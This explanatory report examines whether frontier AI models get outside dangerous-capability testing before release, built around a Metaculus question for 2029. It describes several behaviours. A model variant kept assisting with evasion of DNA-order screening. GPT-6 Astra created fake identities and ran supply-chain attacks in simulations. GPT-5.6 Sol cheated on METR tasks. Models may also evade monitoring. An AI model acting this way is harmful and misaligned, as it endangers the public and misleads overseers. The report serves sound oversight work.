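# Will a frontier AI model be released without third-party evaluation? How to judge releases and estimate the odds

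## What outside testing of AI models is and who does it

Third-party evaluation of an AI model is a test of its dangerous capabilities or behaviour by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor controls. Only some of the most capable models go through such a test before the public can use them. It is therefore an open question whether, in any given year, some developer will release a frontier model that no outsider has tested for dangerous capabilities. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question of this kind for 2029.

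A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. A forecaster has to state how near a model must be to count. Release means that people outside the company can use the model, through a product, a paid interface or weights (the model's numerical parameters) that anyone can download. Developers use their own models internally first, often long before any release, and this internal deployment does not count as release. A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry, cyberattack, autonomous AI research or deception.

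What counts as dangerous in practice depends largely on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which tests the company runs and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the company's first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions.

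A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during or after training, and outside testers may receive an earlier checkpoint than the public gets. Developers report their tests and safeguards in a system card (some say model card), which they publish with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. When outsiders have tested a model, the card is usually the first place to look for a summary of what they found.

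### What an outside evaluator does with a model

The biology test of GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026 is unusually well documented. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. These dates come from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2.

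SecureBio worked with several variants of one checkpoint. In one, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers, which are separate filters that screen requests and answers. Another, called "railfree", had no classifiers and had not learned to refuse dangerous biology requests. The rest had the full safeguards that customers would encounter. Evaluators want a railfree model to learn what the underlying system can do, and a fully guarded one to learn what an ordinary user could get out of it.

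There were four kinds of tests. Knowledge benchmarks consisted of hard questions from biology research and laboratory work. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, the variant without classifiers scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the expert baseline. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures knowledge and not the help a real user would receive. Agentic benchmarks gave the model a long task to complete on its own. In one, it had to get genetic sequences past DNA manufacturers' order screening, and the railfree variant scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. A refusal benchmark measured whether the model refused hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones. Finally, SecureBio's virologists questioned the model by hand.

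GPT-6.2 Astra's capability scores were high but close to those of GPT-6 Astra, up on some tests and down on others. SecureBio considered a gap in the safeguards its most consequential finding. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the DNA-screening task, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1%. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time. Customers would probably not have noticed the gap at launch, since the classifiers blocked these requests throughout. But users can sometimes get around classifiers, and developers switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals still matter.

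Cyber tests differ from other tests because the model can attack real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three test suites. The hardest, FrontierCyber, gives the model a security objective on current software or hardware with no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results included new vulnerabilities in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, which a full attack would also have had to escape. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

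That last observation is slightly at odds with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which is about hardened systems. OpenAI's own tests seem to explain the difference. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a working exploit against a hardened operating system, which the model built within 12 hours. OpenAI's in-house evidence was more alarming than the outside evidence in this case, and OpenAI made the classification, which outside tests inform but don't determine.

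### The evaluators

The best-known research groups each have a speciality. METR, a non-profit, focuses on autonomy. It tests how long and complex a task a model can complete without human help, and whether the model could speed up AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests models on biology.

Commercial firms do much of the security work. Irregular runs offensive cyber tests. Gray Swan tests whether models resist attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI agent that reads it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. None found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Jailbreak and injection tests measure how well a model's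 defences work, but provide little information about how much harm the model could do if those defences failed. A system card can therefore name several outside testers even if only one or two measured a dangerous capability.

The UK and US governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's models, with cyber safeguards off, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to be secure and with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in five hours, according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last much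 longer.

AISI tests what models are inclined to do as well as what they can do. In simulated open-source projects, GPT-6 Astra made fake identities and pushed malicious code. It ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

Other countries have such institutes, but not all of them can run a test alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three published joint exercises of the ten-member international network of institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated data, but there is no record of it running a model.

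### Who pays and who opens the door

Evaluators are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the findings, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units companies use to measure model use). METR is funded by donations, which have grown. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. AISI is publicly funded.

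Access to models is the scarcer resource. Developers decide who gets it and in what form, a point Adan and colleagues take from earlier research on auditing. METR's public list of model evaluations has 15 entries between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and METR does such work only after a model is released. Anyone can test a released model, but testing before release requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that even a cooperative developer may give testers days when they wanted weeks.

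Access also comes with conditions. Assessors for OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. Under Adan and colleagues' stricter definition of independent evaluation, evaluators must be able to choose methods, interpret results and publish without undue influence from the developer, and must have the means to repeat their tests and continue them over time. Few arrangements would meet all of these requirements, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, proposes more attainable ones. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, states that an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or receive any reward that depends on its findings.

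Critics doubt that formal rules like these address the problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to people who move between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some White House officials and AI executives also see the evaluators as too close to the top companies. One example was an outside investigator of an OpenAI incident whose spouse later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation had ended. People in the field respond that it has always been small, and that former lab employees are the ones who know how to test these systems.

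Both sides have a point, but the dispute mostly affects how much to trust a reassuring result. It does not show that any AI company owns or controls METR or SecureBio, so it gives no reason to treat a model they tested as untested.

### From GPT-4 to the embedded evaluators

Outside testing of this kind began with GPT-4. ARC Evals, a small team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and published an account in March 2023. The team mainly wanted to know whether a model could plausibly copy itself and keep running autonomously if no human resisted. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Asterisk asked one of the testers when an evaluator would tell a lab that it could not release a model. The tester said they were still thinking about how this would work. ARC Evals became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

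The number of tests grew over the next two years. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattack. Biology and cyber testers received versions with and without safeguards, and some groups could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

Some evaluators have argued that they are testing in the wrong place, or at least too late. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, since a model can do damage inside the company first. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same argument after a 2026 incident that involved OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began long before any release, so a test of the final checkpoint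 could not have caught it.

The proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside the developer. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what the company's chief executive pledged.

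### Evaluation and audit

Anyone forecasting untested releases needs to distinguish capability evaluations from audits, a distinction that embedded evaluators blur. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things like help make a pathogen or break into a network, while an audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, whether its monitoring works and whether its risk claims hold up. METR was careful about the difference early on. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it never meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

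Some of METR's later work is much closer to an audit. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR checked Anthropic's reasoning against a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went deeper, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Both studies are serious outside scrutiny, but neither tested a particular new model before its release.

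Some testing falls between internal and external. For gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. The reviewers' advice changed the procedure. Although OpenAI ran the experiments itself, it counts this kind of methodology review as one of its three forms of third-party assessment, along with independent evaluations and structured probing by subject experts.

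Companies often promise outside scrutiny without specifying whether outsiders will test their models or audit their procedures. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A developer could keep that pledge by having an auditor inspect its procedures, and still release its next model without any outside testing.

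## How to decide whether a release counts as untested

Metaculus user sandman (2025) posed the question *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. The full title specifies that the evaluation must be of dangerous capabilities. The question opened on January 23, 2025, closes on January 1, 2030 and should resolve two weeks later. Only the title is available, not the full resolution criteria, which are the written rules Metaculus will use to judge the outcome. The title's terms are therefore open to interpretation, and the criteria take precedence wherever they differ from the readings below.

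Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators alone decide the outcome, and they follow the written criteria even where an author's background notes suggest a different answer. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. Forecasters get no score in either case, so a forecast is the probability of Yes given that the question resolves as Yes or No.

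A question's title is probably a fair guide to its criteria, because Metaculus asks authors to make the two match in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, but it can mislead. *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (will_aldred, 2024) asked about tests before 2026, and with a few months to go forecasters gave Google DeepMind 13%, Microsoft 5% and xAI 3%. Odds that low suggest criteria much narrower than the title, perhaps a test by METR in particular. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) also uses the word "frontier". Metaculus resolved it as No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, then annulled the part about 2026.

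The question belongs to an index of how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Metaculus drew the index from a November 2024 workshop, where participants assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose what they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. So the underlying concern is whether anyone outside the companies checks powerful models before people use them. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes how a question's wording can differ from its intent. Where the wording is unclear, as it is here, the intent is a reasonable tie-breaker.

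### Seven judgements

Here, a strict reading requires more of developers, so more releases count as untested. A lenient reading gives them the benefit of the doubt.

| Judgement | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model frontier? | It is within a year of the best | It is the best overall when it comes out |
| Does this count as a release? | Anyone outside the company has access, even selected partners | The general public can use it or download the weights |
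| Is the tester independent? | It has no stake in the developer and no other significant business with it | It is a separate organisation, even an investor |
| Did the test cover dangerous capabilities? | It measured what the model can do in at least one dangerous field | It was any outside safety test in such a field, including a search for jailbreaks |
| Did it come before release? | The developer had the findings before release | The tester had access before release |
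| Was it a test of this model? | The tester had the released model or a late checkpoint | The tester had an early checkpoint or a sibling model |
| Is there public evidence? | A published account names the tester, the field and the main finding | A credible source confirms that the test took place |

How broadly "frontier" is defined probably matters most, because a single untested release is enough to resolve the question as Yes. Suppose each release independently has a 5% chance of being untested. The chance of at least one untested release in a year is then 14% if three releases count as frontier and 79% if thirty do.

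*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports the wide definition, including every general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. One reason to prefer this definition is that a model that could help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one appears. The narrow definition is closer to the everyday sense of "frontier", but people could still dispute which models meet it, since one model can lead in biology and trail in coding. A third option is a compute threshold, meaning a minimum number of arithmetic operations in training. This is precise, but developers often keep the number secret, and better methods let newer models reach the same ability with less computation. If the criteria don't settle the matter, counting models within a few months of the state of the art seems a sensible compromise.

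Releases often happen in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). A gap of days rarely changes the verdict, but some models stay restricted for much longer. Only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1 at its launch in September 2026 (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). Under the strict reading, that is a release, and selected users can misuse a model or let it do damage.

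The lenient reading handles previews better than the strict one. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The strict reading would treat that preview as the release, so any test it made possible would come too late to count, which is absurd. Both readings give the same result for downloadable weights, because the model is released as soon as anyone can download it.

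### What makes a test a third-party test

Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Microsoft's AI red team among OpenAI's outside testers, along with METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models. It counts as a third party under the lenient reading because it is a separate company, but it would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about significant business ties. The strict reading seems right here, since an investor loses money when a launch is delayed. A fee for the test itself is a weaker reason to exclude a tester, provided the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Government institutes count as third parties under both readings.

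A stricter rule would require that testers be free to publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would fail it, because OpenAI had to approve the report. METR (2026) says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Few private tests before release would meet this rule, so the answer for 2029 would already be nearly settled.

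The title names dangerous capabilities, which favours the strict reading of what the test must cover. Companies use broader terms. OpenAI defines third-party assessments as evaluations that support claims about safety capabilities and mitigations, so it could truthfully report one when outsiders had only tried to bypass the safeguards. There is some reason to count those tests too. A tester who gets past the safeguards and obtains instructions for a biological weapon has learned something about what the model can do, though a failed attempt reveals little about its capabilities.

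Under either reading, outside testing in one field should be enough for a release to count as tested, since the title mentions "a" third-party evaluation. This is a low bar. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cites METR's outside testing on automated AI research, which alone would be enough. Yet Anthropic found biology harder to judge, and described its judgement there as much less clear than for earlier models.

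Timing matters because a finding can change the safeguards only if it arrives before launch, as SecureBio's did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A more lenient reading would also count tests that finish after launch, since testers may share rough findings early and need weeks to finish. A test that begins after release shouldn't count under either reading, since almost every release would then qualify as tested.

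It is less obvious how close the tested model must be to the released one. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version without safeguards, which is clearly close enough. Small differences can matter, as SecureBio found with its two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. But developers keep adjusting models until shortly before launch, so requiring the identical checkpoint would disqualify many serious tests.

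Sibling models raise the same problem in a harder form. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one underlying model with different restrictions, and Anthropic reports on both in a single card, so a capability test of the less restricted one covers the other fairly well. A test doesn't carry over when the untested sibling is the stronger one, which is the complaint in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* about OpenAI's Pro models. Some reuse of results has a place in regulation. For example, METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks under the EU's code of practice has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A workable rule is that a test carries over if the tested sibling is at least as capable as the untested one in the field that the outsiders tested.

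### Why silence in a system card is not proof

A model may have had outside testing even if its system card mentions none. The card is the developer's summary, and it may give outside work little space. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives external testing about a page. Testers may have signed agreements that stop them from disclosing what the card leaves out. Governments often say little as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends in tests that go back to November 2023, and it gives some results without naming the model.

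Reports can also come late. SecureBio published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 days after the model's release. A model released in late December 2029 could look untested on January 15, 2030, when the Metaculus question should resolve, even if it had been thoroughly tested.

A model card that doesn't mention outside testing is still evidence that none took place, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the developer reports its tests. Suppose a developer arranges outside tests for 80% of its models and mentions them in 90% of those models' cards. If a card mentions no outside tests, the chance that the model had none is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), or about 71%. If the developer mentions its tests only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70), or about 26%. A forecaster should therefore check the developer's earlier cards, the testers' websites and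 press reports before drawing a conclusion.

Metaculus administrators may not investigate that thoroughly. The site's guidelines exclude questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. Metaculus also warns that a question is biased towards No when it takes a lot of research to show that the event occurred. That bias applies here if the administrators require positive proof that no test took place, which is harder to find than proof of most events. If they accept a model card that doesn't mention a test as proof, the

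 question is biased towards Yes instead.

### A classified government test

If a government agency tests a model's cyberattack skills on classified systems before launch and confirms that the test took place, but publishes no result, the release seems to count as tested under the title's wording, which doesn't require publication. This reading also fits the purpose of the index, because a country whose government tests models in secret is better prepared than one where nobody tests them.

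The lenient reading, which counts a test even if no findings are published, fits this report's title better than the strict reading, as long as the agency that ran the test confirms it and names the field it covered. A developer's remark that it "worked with government partners" shouldn't be enough, since the partners might have done something other than test the model. The case for the strict reading is that without published findings, outsiders can't tell how long the test took or which version of the model the agency had. Brundage and colleagues also lend it some support. They accept that some full reports should go only to company boards, executives and regulators, but they still envisage a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

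If nobody confirms the test, the model will look untested under both readings. Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous when the available material doesn't address the point, but it might equally resolve this one as Yes by mistake. A forecaster who expects more secret testing by 2029 should allow for both outcomes.

### An embedded evaluator who never tests the model

By 2029 outside assessors might spend a whole year inside a company without testing the model it releases that spring, because arrangements like OpenAI's don't guarantee a dangerous-capability test of each new model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported in September that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access. In November it signed up four assessors, each with its own area of work. Some of that work aims to prevent bad behaviour by models and some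 to catch it, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

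The argument for counting an outside review of the company is that it may be more useful than a test of the model. Brundage and colleagues hold that tests of single models miss risks that arise from how a company runs itself. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR made the related point that an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

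But the title is about an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and an assessor who studies the monitoring hasn't done one. Even on the broad view of Brundage and colleagues, audit findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and a major release should trigger a new review. So an evaluator's mere presence shouldn't count under either reading. Under the lenient reading, an embedded evaluator can count if they checked the developer's own capability results for this model before launch, while under the strict reading they must have run or directed a test. If companies replace tests before release with embedded evaluators, the question could therefore resolve Yes in a year when there is more outside scrutiny than today.

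### A declined or unfinished assessment

A release can still count as tested when the developer turns one outside tester away, if another tested the model. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in the British government. But METR tested the model for AI research ability, and Anthropic reported in the model's card that METR's findings were consistent with its own. Mythos 5.1 therefore counts as tested, even though Anthropic turned away a well-qualified tester.

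Unfinished tests are harder to classify. The British institute couldn't properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That gap concerns safeguards, so it doesn't by itself make the model untested for capabilities. Capability tests may also stall. Axios found that testers often share one connection to the model with other groups and reach usage caps before they can complete a large evaluation. A tester may also stop because the results would mean little, as when Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If no other outsider finished a test, such a release is untested under the strict reading, while the lenient one accepts the attempt. The strict reading is more convincing because an attempt without a finding provides no information about the danger.

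A finished test with an inconclusive measurement is different. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those runs were excluded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. This should count as a test under both readings, because an outsider examined a dangerous capability and reached a judgement, however uncertain.

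### Six invented releases

We assume that each model in the table below is the best overall and had no outside tests beyond those mentioned, except where noted.

| Invented release | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| A. A non-profit finishes a biology test on the final checkpoint three weeks before launch, and the system card summarises it | Tested | Tested |
| B. A paid version of a tested model spends more computation on each answer and is more capable; no outsider tests this version | Untested: the test was on a weaker sibling | Tested, through the sibling |
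| C. A model eight months behind the best comes out as downloadable weights, and outsiders first test it a month later | Untested: the test came after release | Outside the question: not frontier |
| D. A government agency confirms a classified cyber test before launch but publishes no finding | Untested: no published finding | Tested |
| E. An embedded evaluator reviews the monitoring of internal AI agents all year but no capability results for this model | Untested | Untested |
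| F. A tester gets four days with an early checkpoint, hits a usage cap and reports no finding | Untested: no finding, and an early checkpoint | Tested |

Five of the six releases count as untested under the strict reading, but only E does under the lenient one. The Metaculus question resolves Yes if even one release is untested, so a year with all six would resolve Yes under both readings. Without E, it would resolve Yes under the strict reading and No under the lenient one.

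## The record of the large American developers

OpenAI and Anthropic normally name at least one outside tester for their best models, and both published system cards on launch day for their newest ones. The other three large American developers have named outside testers less often. Google and Meta named none for their main models of early 2025 but named some for those of early 2026. xAI named none for Grok 4 or Grok 4.1.

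The table lists 22 releases, chosen because they were flagships or because people disputed whether outsiders had tested them. For Google, Meta and xAI it stops in spring 2026, so Gemini 4 and the later Grok and Meta models are missing. Most of the evidence on those three companies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its previous edition. "By June 3, 2026" means that the institute had the document when it stopped collecting evidence.

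| Release | Named outside testers | Access before release? | System card or equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | None | None known before the "experimental" launch | April 16, 2025 |
| Llama 4, April 5, 2025 | None | None known | Same day |
| GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | None | None known | None |
| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | None | Yes, according to xAI | August 20, 2025 |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, AISI, CAISI and others | Yes | Same day |
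| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Yes | Same day |
| Grok 4.1, November 17, 2025 | None | None known | Same day |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | None for this version | None known for this version | None of its own |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Yes, according to Google | By June 3, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | None for this version | None known for this version | None of its own |
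| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 (selected partners) | METR | Yes, to an early version | At launch |
| Muse Spark (Meta), spring 2026 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Yes, according to Meta | By June 3, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | AISI | Yes | By June 3, 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, AISI, CAISI | Yes | By June 3, 2026 |
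| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 | METR | Yes | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Yes | Before general release |
| Claude Opus 5, summer 2026 | AISI | Yes | Summer 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | METR | Yes | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Irregular, AISI, Apollo Research | Yes | Same day |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | METR | Yes | Same day |
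| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9, 2026 | METR, AISI | Yes, METR to an early snapshot | Same day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 17, 2026 | SecureBio, AISI | Yes | Same day |

### The newest Claude and GPT models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, as the 5.1 pair did. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR's (2026) observations in the system card date from September 23, almost seven weeks before launch. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

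A forecaster who applies the strict reading might still hesitate over this release. In its later study of Anthropic, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept training the model afterwards. AISI also tested the model, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists that work under the card's alignment chapter, so the tests probably covered the model's behavior rather than its capabilities.

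METR's tests of Claude models have also come to depend more on information from Anthropic, partly because METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the models fully. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated in March 2026 that an early Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR was already reaching the limits of its method. METR (2026) later tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

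By September, METR's own tests played a smaller part in its evaluations. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it knew of earlier models, complemented by a few tests of its own. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks and noted that it hadn't set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies.

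These still count as third-party evaluations, since METR ran tests and reached its own judgement. But they are narrow. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers AI research and development, so its report would leave dangerous biology or cyberattack abilities to other testers. AISI filled part of that gap for Opus 5, and Anthropic says the model's card includes the institute's cyber range results. AISI didn't do the same before the release of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had turned it away. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* rates Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, as the most capable publicly available model at its release, by a healthy margin.

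OpenAI has used a wider range of testers. The contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card that OpenAI published on launch day shows alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, and a separate AISI test of how well people can monitor the model. Irregular tested its cyberattack capabilities. SecureBio's biology test, which carries a date, is the clearest evidence that outsiders tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that model's card also includes an AISI alignment test.

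AISI's cyber results for the same model are less useful for establishing dates, because EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported them on December 1, two weeks after launch. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests in the institute's hardest range, while the control model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every one.

OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day as Astra. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI gave the two models the same ratings for cyberattack and biology and rated Sol lower on AI self-improvement. The outside tests of Astra therefore cover Sol reasonably well.

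### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 and called it experimental. Paying subscribers and developers could use it immediately, and free users could within days. The model immediately ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Google published no model card with it. In early April, a Google product head told TechCrunch that the company uses experimental releases to collect feedback, that it would publish the card when the model became generally available, and that it had already done its own safety tests. Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after launch.

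Google's explanation has some merit, because a card for a model that is still changing soon goes out of date. It is a weaker reason to delay outside testing. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside organisations access to "Gemini 2.5 Pro (Preview 05-06)", with safety filters off, to test for autonomy, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and harms to society. Google released that preview on May 6, six weeks after the public first used the model. There may have been an earlier round of outside tests, but none appears in the institute's entry.

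The outside testers could still have influenced the version that Google made generally available in June. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was released without third-party evaluation therefore depends on which date counts as the release date. March 25 seems right, since people could have misused the model from then on, whatever Google called the release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and didn't surpass o3, the company's reasoning model at the time.

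That holds up fairly well. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, with a system card and outside tests, and o3 was clearly more capable and would have been more useful to anyone seeking help with a dangerous project. Still, GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the previous year, and would count as frontier under Brundage and colleagues' one-year definition.

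Both companies decided for themselves how to label their releases, and no outsider could overrule them. Developers still use such labels, but they no longer necessarily omit the documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, but still reports risk evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full card for a release that the company described as an October update. In April 2025, OpenAI probably wouldn't have published a card for such a release.

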